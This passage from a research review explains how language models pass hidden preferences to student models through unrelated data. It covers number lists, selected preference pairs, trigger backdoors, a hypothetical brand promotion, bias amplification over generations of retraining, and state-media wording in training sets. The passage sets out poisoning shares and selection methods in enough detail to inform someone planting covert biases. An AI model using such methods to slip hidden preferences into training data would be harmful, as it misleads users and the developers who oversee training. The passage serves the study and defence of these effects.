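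Draganov and colleagues examined such mixtures more closely, using Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean samples. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the share mattered, and doubling the number of poisoned samples brought no advantage. Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number instead, probably because they had a trigger. Draganov and colleagues used no trigger, so every clean sample trained the student to write without the hidden liking. However, their two sets differed only twofold in size, so the comparison can't show that the share alone would decide the outcome in a dataset of millions.

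If the share of biased data determines whether the bias takes hold, someone who contributes 0.1% of a training set has little chance of planting a general preference through unrelated text. A hidden bias tied to a trigger may not follow the same rule, since Clarke and colleagues' backdoor, which made a model speak German, became stronger when they added clean data.

The usual test, which asks a model to name its favourite, is also artificial. People seldom ask a shopping assistant or a search tool for its favourite leader, and a model that answers "Reagan" may still summarise his tax policy fairly. Questions about favourites can also miss a bias. Feng and colleagues found that many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story. They recommend measuring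 both kinds of answer. For political and commercial bias, it would be more useful to test whether the student's summaries and recommendations change, as Chaudhari and colleagues did for visible advertisements.

None of these teams tried to transmit a preference for a product. An unknown brand such as Gibble might be especially hard to promote through unrelated text, because the student has no associations with the name for training to strengthen. The method would be more likely to work for a famous brand that many people already praise online.

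## Theories of why unrelated text can carry a bias

Lists of numbers written by a biased teacher model can pass on a preference for cats to a student model, but not a preference for dolphins. The lists usually have no effect on a student from another model family, although ordinary prose can transfer a bias between families. Researchers have proposed five explanations of how such text carries a bias. Some describe where the signal is in the text, and others describe what changes inside the student. The explanations therefore overlap, and evidence for one is not always evidence against another.

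### Shared starting weights

A model uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on one task can change how it does another. Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Its tendency to name owls is *b*, and its output on a number task is *a* + *b*. Training one copy, the teacher, to name owls more often raises *b* by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match that output. Both weights affect the number output equally, so training raises each by 0.05. The student's tendency to name owls has risen half as much as the teacher's, although it trained only on numbers.

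Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prove a general version of this. The teacher takes one small training step of any kind, which changes its weights by ε Δθ(teacher). The student takes one step towards copying the teacher's outputs on any inputs *x*, in the direction Δθ(student). If both started from the same weights, then for a model with one output and a squared-error loss

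Δθ(student) · Δθ(teacher) ≈ 2ε × average over *x* of [*g*(*x*) · Δθ(teacher)]²

where *g*(*x*) measures how the output on *x* responds to each weight. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the product is exactly zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher had trained to do.

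The proof requires the student and teacher to share their starting weights. A student with different starting weights already differs from the teacher in ways unrelated to owls, and copying the teacher mostly moves it towards the teacher's starting weights. The experiments fit this. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed animal preferences to each other through numbers, but mismatched pairs involving GPT-4.1 mini or nano did not do so reliably. According to an OpenAI developer cited in the paper, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share their starting weights, while the two smaller models do not.

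Cloud and colleagues also put the number lists into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on them. The preference did not reliably appear, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset, so the lists probably don't contain a message that the model can read in its prompt.

Researchers ran a cleaner test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added spare outputs that play no part in classification, then trained a student network to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights learned to recognise digits without training on any. A student with different starting weights learned less, and only if it had first trained to copy the untrained teacher. In one test its accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing. Similar behaviour can therefore partly replace shared starting weights,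 at least in a small network.

The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, but in practice students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. It doesn't predict the size of the effect or explain why a preference for cats transfers but one for dolphins doesn't. It also doesn't explain how Draganov and colleagues passed a liking for Ronald Reagan from Gemma to Qwen.

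### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that individual tokens carry the bias. As Nief and colleagues summarise the proposal, a model cannot adjust the probability of every token independently, because it computes them all from an internal vector with far fewer entries than there are tokens. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087", and raising the probability of "087" raises that of "owl". A teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student trained on "087" becomes slightly more likely to answer "owl".

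Three findings suggest that entangled numbers are not the whole explanation. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, although their order should hardly matter if entanglement alone caused it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, cite a finding that the preference still passed to students when the training data excluded entangled tokens. They also point out that a student with a planted liking for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, even though a general rise in the probability of "cat" should make that answer more common too.

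Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, who reported the finding about excluded tokens in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, attribute the effect to divergence tokens instead. These are the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Suppose a list begins 693, 738, 556. At most positions, a teacher that favours cats and one that favours owls would write the same digit, so a reader couldn't tell from those digits which teacher wrote the list. At a few positions, one would write 4 and the other 7. Divergence tokens made up about 5% to 18% of the text, and when the team left them out of the training loss, the transfer disappeared.

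On this account, new lists should strengthen the transfer more than repeated ones, because each new divergence token rules out some other preferences the teacher might have had. Feng and colleagues found this pattern. The account also explains why mixing in another teacher's lists weakens the effect, since the two teachers' divergence tokens favour different answers. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts also mostly suppressed the transfer.

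The teacher's confidence at these positions may also matter. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, while the preference for eagles transferred best with more random sampling. They suggest that a single choice is enough to show a confident teacher's preference, but that many samples are needed when the teacher divides its probability between several digits.

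Divergence tokens show where the signal sits. They don't explain why learning to predict a few digits should make a model talk about cats.

### Steering vectors

As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards cheerful replies. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" works much like adding a steering vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's lists learns to add a similar one. They measured both shifts on the same number tasks:

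*v*(teacher) = average of [*h*(cat prompt) − *h*(neutral prompt)]

*v*(student) = average of [*h*(after training) − *h*(before training)]

where *h* is the activation. The student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. In a control student trained on neutral lists, the similarity stayed at about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

The team then removed *v*(teacher) from the teacher's activations while keeping the cat prompt, and its lists lost nearly all their effect. The lists did pass on the preference when the team dropped the prompt and added the vector instead. In the student, cancelling the learned shift removed more than half of the preference but not all of it, so a single vector is not the full explanation.

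This account explains better than the others why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original Qwen model named the animal when they added its vector, then trained a student in the usual way. The two results had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made Qwen name those animals, and none of the four preferences transferred. The preference for peacocks, an apparent exception, transferred when the team trained the student for ten passes instead of two.

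The account may also explain why number lists rarely work across model families. Adding a cat vector has effects that most models would share, such as more talk of cats, and side effects specific to one model. Keeping only the numbers leaves mainly the side effects. Consistent with this, OLMo's steering vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

A student usually needs thousands of lists to learn the vector. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the task as recovering a direction from noisy evidence, where errors that are tiny in any one training step can dominate the final result. Rescaling the student's update to correct for these errors brought the recovered direction substantially closer to the teacher's.

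The evidence about the training method is weaker. Developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Yet plain gradient descent was enough for transfer in the digit network. Another team reports that it can also work in language models after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

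The token and vector accounts may describe different parts of one process. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines a bias towards particular answer letters and finds some support for both accounts. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the transferred bias to a quarter of its size, which was no more than noise. Token entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly, and the researchers could steer the model using a direction in its later layers that corresponded to the bias. In Phi-3-medium, they found such a direction even though the model's choice of letters had not changed, so testing only its answers would have missed it.

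### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the probabilities a model gives to whole replies. For a system prompt *s*, a user's prompt *p* and a reply *r*, they assume

log *P*(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*p*, *r*)

Here φ(*s*) is a vector for the system prompt and ψ(*p*, *r*) is a vector for the prompt and reply together. You can think of the entries as features, such as formality or an interest in animals, though the real entries may not match anything we have a name for. A system prompt with a large entry for animals raises the probability of replies that also have a large entry for animals.

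This is a strong assumption. It means that about 10,000 underlying patterns are enough to closely reproduce an enormous table with a row for every system prompt, a column for every combination of prompt and reply, and a log-probability in each cell. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, examined samples of such tables and found this structure in a wide range of models. They could also generate a reply to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), which share the title *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* with the paper, the structure is absent from untrained models and emerges during pre-training.

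If the assumption holds, a system prompt moves the model in the direction *v* = φ(*s*) − φ(none), where "none" means no system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues use this to score the pairs in a preference dataset, each of which has a chosen reply *r*⁺ and a rejected reply *r*⁻:

score = [log *P*(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log *P*(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log *P*(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log *P*(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

≈ *v* · [ψ(*p*, *r*⁺) − ψ(*p*, *r*⁻)]

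The first bracket is the teacher's log-odds for the chosen reply with the system prompt, and the second is the same quantity without it. Suppose a user asks how to plan a household budget, and the system prompt expresses a love of owls. Without the system prompt, the teacher's odds for the chosen reply over the rejected one are 60:40. With it they are 62:38. The score is

log(62 ÷ 38) − log(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.4895 − 0.4055 = 0.084

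Neither reply has to mention an owl. The chosen one might just be a little warmer in tone.

The team's method, logit-linear selection, keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them without the system prompt. Shetty (2026) describes the main tests in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. OLMo2-7B scored the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset, and the team kept the top tenth after removing pairs directly related to the target. Some students then mentioned the target animal when answering general questions, and one answer about budgeting included an elephant. Others replied in a language absent from the training data or took on the persona of a despotic ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* confirms in a separate test that training on selected pairs strengthened the chosen trait more than training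 on random pairs did.

### Why small differences add up

A score of 0.084 is far too small to matter alone. But under the linear assumption, training moves the student roughly in the direction of the sum of the difference vectors ψ(*p*, *r*⁺) − ψ(*p*, *r*⁻). Suppose *v* has length 1, and each difference vector has a component of 0.084 along *v* and an unrelated component of length 1 in a random direction. After *n* pairs, the components along *v* add up to 0.084*n*. The unrelated components partly cancel, since the chosen reply may be shorter than the rejected one in one pair and longer in the next, so their sum has a typical length of only √*n*.

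| Pairs | Total along *v* | Typical length of the unrelated part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 | 1 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 840 | 100 | 8.4 |

With these figures, the owl direction becomes larger than the unrelated part at about 142 pairs and is much larger at 10,000. The selection is essential because, in the full dataset, pairs that lean away from owls would offset many of those that lean towards them.

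Real pairs also differ in other ways. If the chosen replies are more polite, for example, the politeness adds up too, and the student learns it along with the target. Similarly, Aden-Ali and colleagues expect ordinary instruction data to work less well because its examples are less varied and share another strong direction that competes with the target.

The same reasoning applies to number lists, even though nobody selects them by score. A teacher with an owl prompt tends to write lists that are more probable with the prompt than without it. The average of log *P*(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log *P*(*r* | *p*) over everything the teacher might write is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. The lists therefore lean slightly towards *v* on average.

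Shetty also proves that if the linear assumption holds and the teacher resembles the student before training, the shift in the student's preferences will correlate with the one the system prompt would have caused. The proof does not specify the size of the shift.

### Transfer between model families

Unrelated models have unrelated weights, so a direction in one model's weights has no meaning in another's. The vectors ψ(*p*, *r*) describe texts instead, and Syla and Li add the assumption that these vectors are roughly the same in different models and hardly change during fine-tuning. This is plausible because models learn from much the same human writing. If a sentimental reply fits a love of owls in one model, it probably does in another, and a prompt-reply pair that scores highly with one teacher will push other students the same way. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that subsets chosen with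 one model also worked on students from other model families.

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for a bias to transfer in one small training step. It doesn't show that transfer always requires them, so it doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. But shared starting weights alone give no reason to expect such transfer.

Number lists rarely transfer a bias between model families, which log-linearity does not easily explain. Syla and Li report that the linear relationships between prompts stay consistent across models even when the continuations are random tokens, so one might expect number lists to transfer too. Perhaps these relationships are more consistent across models for prose than for digits. The steering-vector account also suggests that prose should transfer better, because preference pairs written in ordinary prose keep some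 shared meaning after filtering, while number lists keep almost none.

The linear approximation may also be too inaccurate to explain such small effects. If a reply has a log-probability of −100, a 1% error is 1.0, about twelve times the score in the budget example. The selection uses the model's exact probabilities, so it avoids this problem, but the explanation of why it works relies on the approximation. *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides from a Stanford seminar, ends with the question of whether low-rank structure explains the effects.

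### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a "LoRA artifact". In their experiments with numbers, the transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at middle ranks, declined at high ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights of three models. If these results held generally, developers could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

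In July 2026 Feng and colleagues replied that the pattern came from the training settings. Earlier teams had compared ranks at a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but in this version of LoRA lower ranks need a higher rate. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at middle ranks when they used Nief and colleagues' rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank and discarded any model that had stopped writing coherent text, the preference also transferred at low ranks and the peak disappeared.

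With 10,000 lists, no learning rate transferred the bias at rank 256 or when the team trained all the weights. But with 250,000 lists, students at every rank acquired a liking for owls or dogs. Students with all their weights trained came close to these students as the number of lists rose towards a million.

Two details in the reply suggest how the earlier studies could have missed this. The dataset that Blank and colleagues released was less varied than it should have been, because they used the same random seed for every request. The first numbers in its responses were about as unpredictable as a draw from 100 equally likely values, compared with nearly 800 in fresh data. Sampled answers can also hide a preference. In one run that trained all the weights, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave that word was rising throughout.

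The reply refutes the claim that the effect exists only under LoRA. It supports a narrower one, that LoRA at low ranks transfers a preference from far fewer examples. It leaves Nief and colleagues' findings about context standing, because Feng and colleagues varied the rank, the learning rate and the amount of data but not the system prompt. These are the shares of answers that named the wolf, for students with a rank-32 add-on:

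| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In every column, the student whose training prompt matched the test has the highest figure, though its lead is small when there was no prompt. Nief and colleagues switched the add-on off at some tokens and left it on at others to find where in the input the preference arose. They recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles with the add-on active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except that word. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect depended instead on the standard markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and it disappeared when they trained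 without those markers. These tests used 10,000 lists and LoRA, so the dependence on context might weaken with more data or when developers train all the weights.

The reply also doesn't retest the cases in which Nief and colleagues found no transfer, such as the dolphin and Llama 3.1. In the same paper, Feng and colleagues trained a small OLMo model on preference pairs chosen by the log-linear score. Its liking for owls grew with the rank of the add-on in open-ended answers, though not in one-word answers. With number lists, higher ranks had made transfer harder. Feng and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. A student that only has to learn one steering vector should need only a low rank, and log-linearity does not refer to rank. Until someone explains the difference, a developer can't assume that settings that suppress the transfer of a hidden preference through number lists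 will also suppress it through preference data.

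## Simulations of training on model output over many generations

Most of the experiments described so far had one teacher and one student. If the student's answers train another model, and that model's answers train a third, a bias passes along a chain and can grow, shrink or stay the same at each step. Researchers simulate such chains by repeatedly retraining a model on its own output.

### Bias amplification and model collapse

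In bias amplification, a bias grows from one generation of models to the next. In model collapse, each generation loses some variety and rare content, until the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The two often occur together, but they can have different causes.

Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a small religious festival, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If a developer samples 1,000 documents from the model, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the festival, in which case a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about it. Sampling can also remove one side of a dispute. If 60% of documents favour one party and 40% its rival, chance moves the share up or down in each generation until one side disappears. Documents favouring the larger party are the ones that remain in 60% of such chains of models, so the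 party's average share across many chains stays at 60% even though each chain ends up one-sided.

Bias is amplified over generations only if each round of training shifts it in the same direction. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If 70% of the nurses in the data are women, and 70% of the nurses the model writes about are women, it passes the bias on unchanged. A model that always chooses the more likely option exaggerates the bias, which may have happened in the Gibble experiment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models over-represent common views, so synthetic data tends to leave out rare ones, and that this effect compounds with each round.

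### A recurrence for the growth of a bias

A simple formula shows how these pushes might add up. It is an illustration, not a finding:

next bias = (1 − *s*) × original bias + *s* × *k* × current bias

Here *s* is the share of synthetic data in each generation's training set, and the rest is human-written text with the original bias. The factor *k* is the amplification per generation, so *k* = 1 means that a model passes on exactly the bias it has. With an original bias of 10% and *s* = 0.5, the formula gives:

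| *k* | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.2 | 11.0% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| 1.8 | 14.0% | 26.4% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 15.0% | 35.0% | no limit |

If *s* × *k* is below 1, the bias settles at (1 − *s*) × original bias ÷ (1 − *s* × *k*). Each generation passes on *s* × *k* of its current bias, so what remains of any earlier bias shrinks every time, and the human text limits the total. If *s* × *k* is 1 or more, the bias keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, since no share can exceed 100%. In a fully closed loop (*s* = 1), there is no human text to limit the bias, so any *k* above 1 makes it keep growing.

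In practice, *k* is unlikely to stay constant, because a bias close to its maximum has little room to grow. Short simulations can also mislead. In the table, with *k* = 1.8, an experiment that stopped after five generations would measure about half of the eventual bias.

### Political slant in a retrained news model

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of GPT-2, a small early language model. They trained generation 0 on 1,518 American news articles, 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Generation 0 then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and the team trained generation 1 on the continuations alone. They repeated this process up to generation 10. They measured the slant of the output with a classifier that had scored 0.92 out of 1 on human-written articles.

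Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 produced leaned right and hardly any leaned left. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and retraining on synthetic text raised it to a peak of 67.6% in generation 6. The centrist share stayed at roughly a third, so the increase came almost entirely from a fall in the left-leaning share. One original article discussed Donald Trump's electoral dilemma over immigration, but by generation 4 its synthetic version mostly praised his character.

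The method probably exaggerated the effect. GPT-2 always wrote its most probable next token, which can turn a slight bias into a consistent one. The text also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by generation 10, so the classifier was labelling text unlike the real journalism it was trained on. The rise in the early generations is therefore better evidence than the plateau at the end.

Wang and colleagues argue that amplification and collapse have separate mechanisms. Of the model's 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 whose weights changed in step with the slant and 1,033 whose weights changed in step with the quality of the text. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This suggests that the two processes are unrelated, but it does not show that different neurons cause them.

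### Gender gaps in newer models

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a less closed loop. In each round, half the data was fresh human-written biographies, balanced by gender, and half was biographies that Llama-3.1-8B generated from a prompt naming a profession but no gender. Over successive rounds, the salaries the model recommended for men rose and those for women fell. In a hiring test, it chose candidates with Arabic names less and less often.

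For most professions, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men, yet training on them widened the pay gap in men's favour. Counting the women and men in the synthetic data would not have predicted this.

The direction of the shift also depended on the model. In single-round tests, four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights shifted towards men, as Llama had, and the gap was generally wider in larger models. GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model shifted towards women. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training in fairness had made it favour under-represented groups, and that its own output then reinforced this. If they are right, training a model on its own output strengthens whichever bias it already has, which may not match the familiar stereotype.

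In August 2026, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, reported a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 biographies from 28 professions. They tested how well the model recognised a person's profession, and for each profession *c* measured

gap(*c*) = *P*(correct | man, *c*) − *P*(correct | woman, *c*)

Their overall score combines the squares of these gaps, so a gap in either direction raises it. In some runs the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in others it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. Training either continued from the previous generation's weights or restarted each time from an earlier version of the model.

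| Training and type of synthetic text | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, completions | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, completions | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

A control model trained repeatedly on the human biographies stayed between about 11 and 13, so repetition alone doesn't explain the rise. The model in the first row became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones.

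Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first generation supports this, since the gap grew in all four runs while scores on the academic test MMLU barely moved in most of them. The later generations support it less well. In the first row, the MMLU score fell from 42% to 32%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. In the second row, the score fell to 24.6% and the gender gap returned almost to its starting value. A model that can no longer recognise professions reliably may treat men and women more equally only because it makes more mistakes about everyone.

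In most of the restarted runs, the score jumped once and then fluctuated, which resembles the recurrence below its threshold more than runaway growth. In one run it fell by three points and rose by four in the next generation, so small changes in this score mean little. Different measures also moved in different directions. In the first row, the score on a test of sensitivity to gender stereotypes doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, but on another test the model's preference for stereotyped sentences ended slightly below where it began.

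### Iterated learning and the direction of drift

Cognitive scientists had already studied chains like these in people. In iterated learning, each person learns a language or a set of categories from examples that the previous person produced, then produces examples for the next. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, applied the theory to language models. Each learner starts with the same prior *P*₀(*h*), its initial belief in each possible rule *h*, and updates it on the examples *d*:

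*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*₀(*h*)

Suppose a model's prior favours the rule "recommend famous shops" over "recommend obscure shops" by 60 to 40. Its predecessor's examples weakly favour the second rule, under which they are 1.2 times as probable. The updated odds for the first rule are (60 ÷ 40) ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, so it remains the likelier one. If the model acts on the likelier rule, its own examples recommend famous shops, and the next model's prior and evidence both favour that rule. Ren and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a long enough chain of models settles on a rule that their shared prior favours, among those that any selection step allows.

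The theory implies that a planted bias such as the Gibble advertisement should fade over a long chain if it runs against the models' prior, unless strong examples or some form of selection preserve it. An existing stereotype should persist without either. But this assumes that every generation starts with the same prior, and the prior changes when developers continue training the same weights.

The experiments broadly fit the theory. In one, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral guessed which of five objects switched on a light, and each round's guess supplied the examples for the next. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and mentioned in the prompt that the screen should be turned off afterwards. Over the rounds, the models became more confident that the screen did not switch on the light, especially when the examples gave little evidence about the screen.

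In another test, the models invented acronyms in batches of 20, with each batch modelled on the one before. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms spelled common words, the share that did so rose from 20% to about 94% over later batches. When the team used only acronyms that were not common words as examples for the next batch, the share ended at 25%. These models learned from examples in their prompts, and their weights did not change. A third test changed the weights by repeatedly training Llama-2-7B on its own answers, which another model had ranked for helpfulness. The answers grew longer and longer.

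More data per generation should slow the drift, because it gives the evidence more weight relative to the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tests the theory with fine-tuning and transfers 50,000 passages from each generation to the next. It argues that this much data slows the amplification but doesn't eliminate it.

### Groups that disappear and checks that miss it

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied longer chains of image models in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In some chains, each classifier trained on the previous one's labels. On altered pictures of digits, with colour standing in for a social group, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations and unfairness between the groups increased. In other chains, each image generator trained on the previous one's pictures. With photographs of celebrities, the minority group fell to 0% of the generated images within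 ten generations.

It was hard to predict who would benefit. One chain of generators drifted towards shapes resembling an 8, which happened to belong to the favoured class, while the balance between the groups hardly changed. In a second chain, the favoured group took over as well. These effects come mostly from collapse, and they show that losing variety can disadvantage a group even without a consistent bias against it.

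When Wyllie and colleagues checked each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair. They could see the decline in accuracy and fairness only by checking against the original data. This may be the finding most relevant to language models, because a developer who uses an earlier model to grade a new one could miss a drift that both models share.

### Human data, selection and corrective teachers

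Including human text in the training data can stop or reverse the drift. When Wang and colleagues mixed 10% of the real articles into every round, the right-leaning share fell from 53.7% at the start to 41.9% in generation 10. Keeping all earlier training data had nearly the same effect (42.7%). Both methods also prevented collapse.

However, human text moves a model towards whatever slant the text has. In another chain, Wang and colleagues used only centrist human-written articles. Keeping 10% of them prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They count this as amplification, although the output was still less centrist than the articles.

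Developers can also choose which outputs to keep. In the work on images, an even mixture of real and synthetic data slowed the decline, and balancing the groups more evenly in training batches often reduced unfairness. Balancing did not help with one dataset of faces, because the first generator produced too few usable images of some racial groups. For the language model whose answers grew longer, Ren and colleagues told the judging model to prefer concise answers, which limited the growth without making the answers much less helpful. When they demanded brevity more strongly, the answers got worse.

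Selection counteracts only the biases it tests for. In the experiment with the light, the team had the models check their guesses against the first eight examples, which fitted the biased and unbiased rules equally well. With this check, one version of GPT-3.5 explained more examples correctly (7.4 instead of 5.6), but the share of runs that ended with the planted belief about the screen rose from 80% to 100%. Similarly, a filter for factual accuracy could leave a political slant in place.

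A teacher can reduce a bias, which corresponds to a *k* below 1. Cho and colleagues saw a small reduction when a teacher with ordinary safety training wrote the stories. GPT-4o-mini's shift towards women shows that a correction can go past equality.

### Closed loops and commercial training

These simulations are closer to a worst case than to the way companies train models. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that each model's synthetic data came only from the model just before it, whereas data on the web may come from many models of different ages. Companies also add new human text, filter what they collect and train on people's preferences. The largest language model in the multi-generation training experiments had 8 billion weights, and the study from August 2026 used one with half a billion.

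But with 80% synthetic data, as in Solar Open's mid-training, the recurrence's threshold falls to *k* = 1.25, so modest amplification would matter more there than in a stage with mostly human text. This does not show that Solar Open is close to runaway bias, because the 80% figure covers only one stage and the data came partly from other groups' models.

Using several teachers should dilute a bias that only one of them has. If a company trains a student on review summaries taken equally from ten models, and one of them advertises Gibble in 70% of its summaries, only 7% of the student's examples contain the advertisement. Opposite political slants could also partly cancel out. But a stereotype that all ten models learned from the same web text would not be diluted.

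## Measurements of state media in training data and model answers

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, some of which governments write or direct. Two large studies from 2026 measured how much of this government text reaches training data and looked for its effects on models' answers. These effects are harder to measure in commercial chatbots than in a laboratory, because outsiders can't retrain a chatbot without the text and compare the two versions.

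### Official wording in a Chinese dataset

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented six studies, five of them about China. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

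The first study searched for this wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web crawls. The team compared five-word sequences and counted a match when a document's similarity to an official article was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of about 189 million documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of them shared copied text, and the other judged that 95% did.

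The match rate varied widely by subject. It was close to the average for pages about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions. As with the poisoned review summaries, material that makes up little of a dataset overall can still be a large share of the text on one subject.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The domain with the most matches supplied about 4,000 of the 3.1 million documents, and the top ten included the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matching pages shared passages with official articles rather than reprinting them in full. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. If so, a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still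 collect most of these phrases.

The team also found that these matches outnumber matches for wording from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 12 to 1. This is a fairer figure than the 41 to 1 ratio they also report, which compares wording found anywhere on the web with pages from Wikipedia's own site.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models could finish official phrases. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was nearly identical to the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They were no more likely to complete phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, such as standard copyright notices.

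One memorised phrase combines slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". A model could learn these from any page that repeats them, so completing the phrase doesn't prove that the developer collected the original newspaper article. For stronger evidence, the team also tested the models on randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts, and the models reproduced some of them.

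The team later repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing (2026), a member of the team, reports much higher memorisation rates. Changes in the method may explain part of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team now looks for the ending anywhere in a reply, not only at the start. They applied this rule to both old and new models, but the new models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which leaves more room for a match. The new models were also told to continue the text without comment.

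### Further training on scripted news

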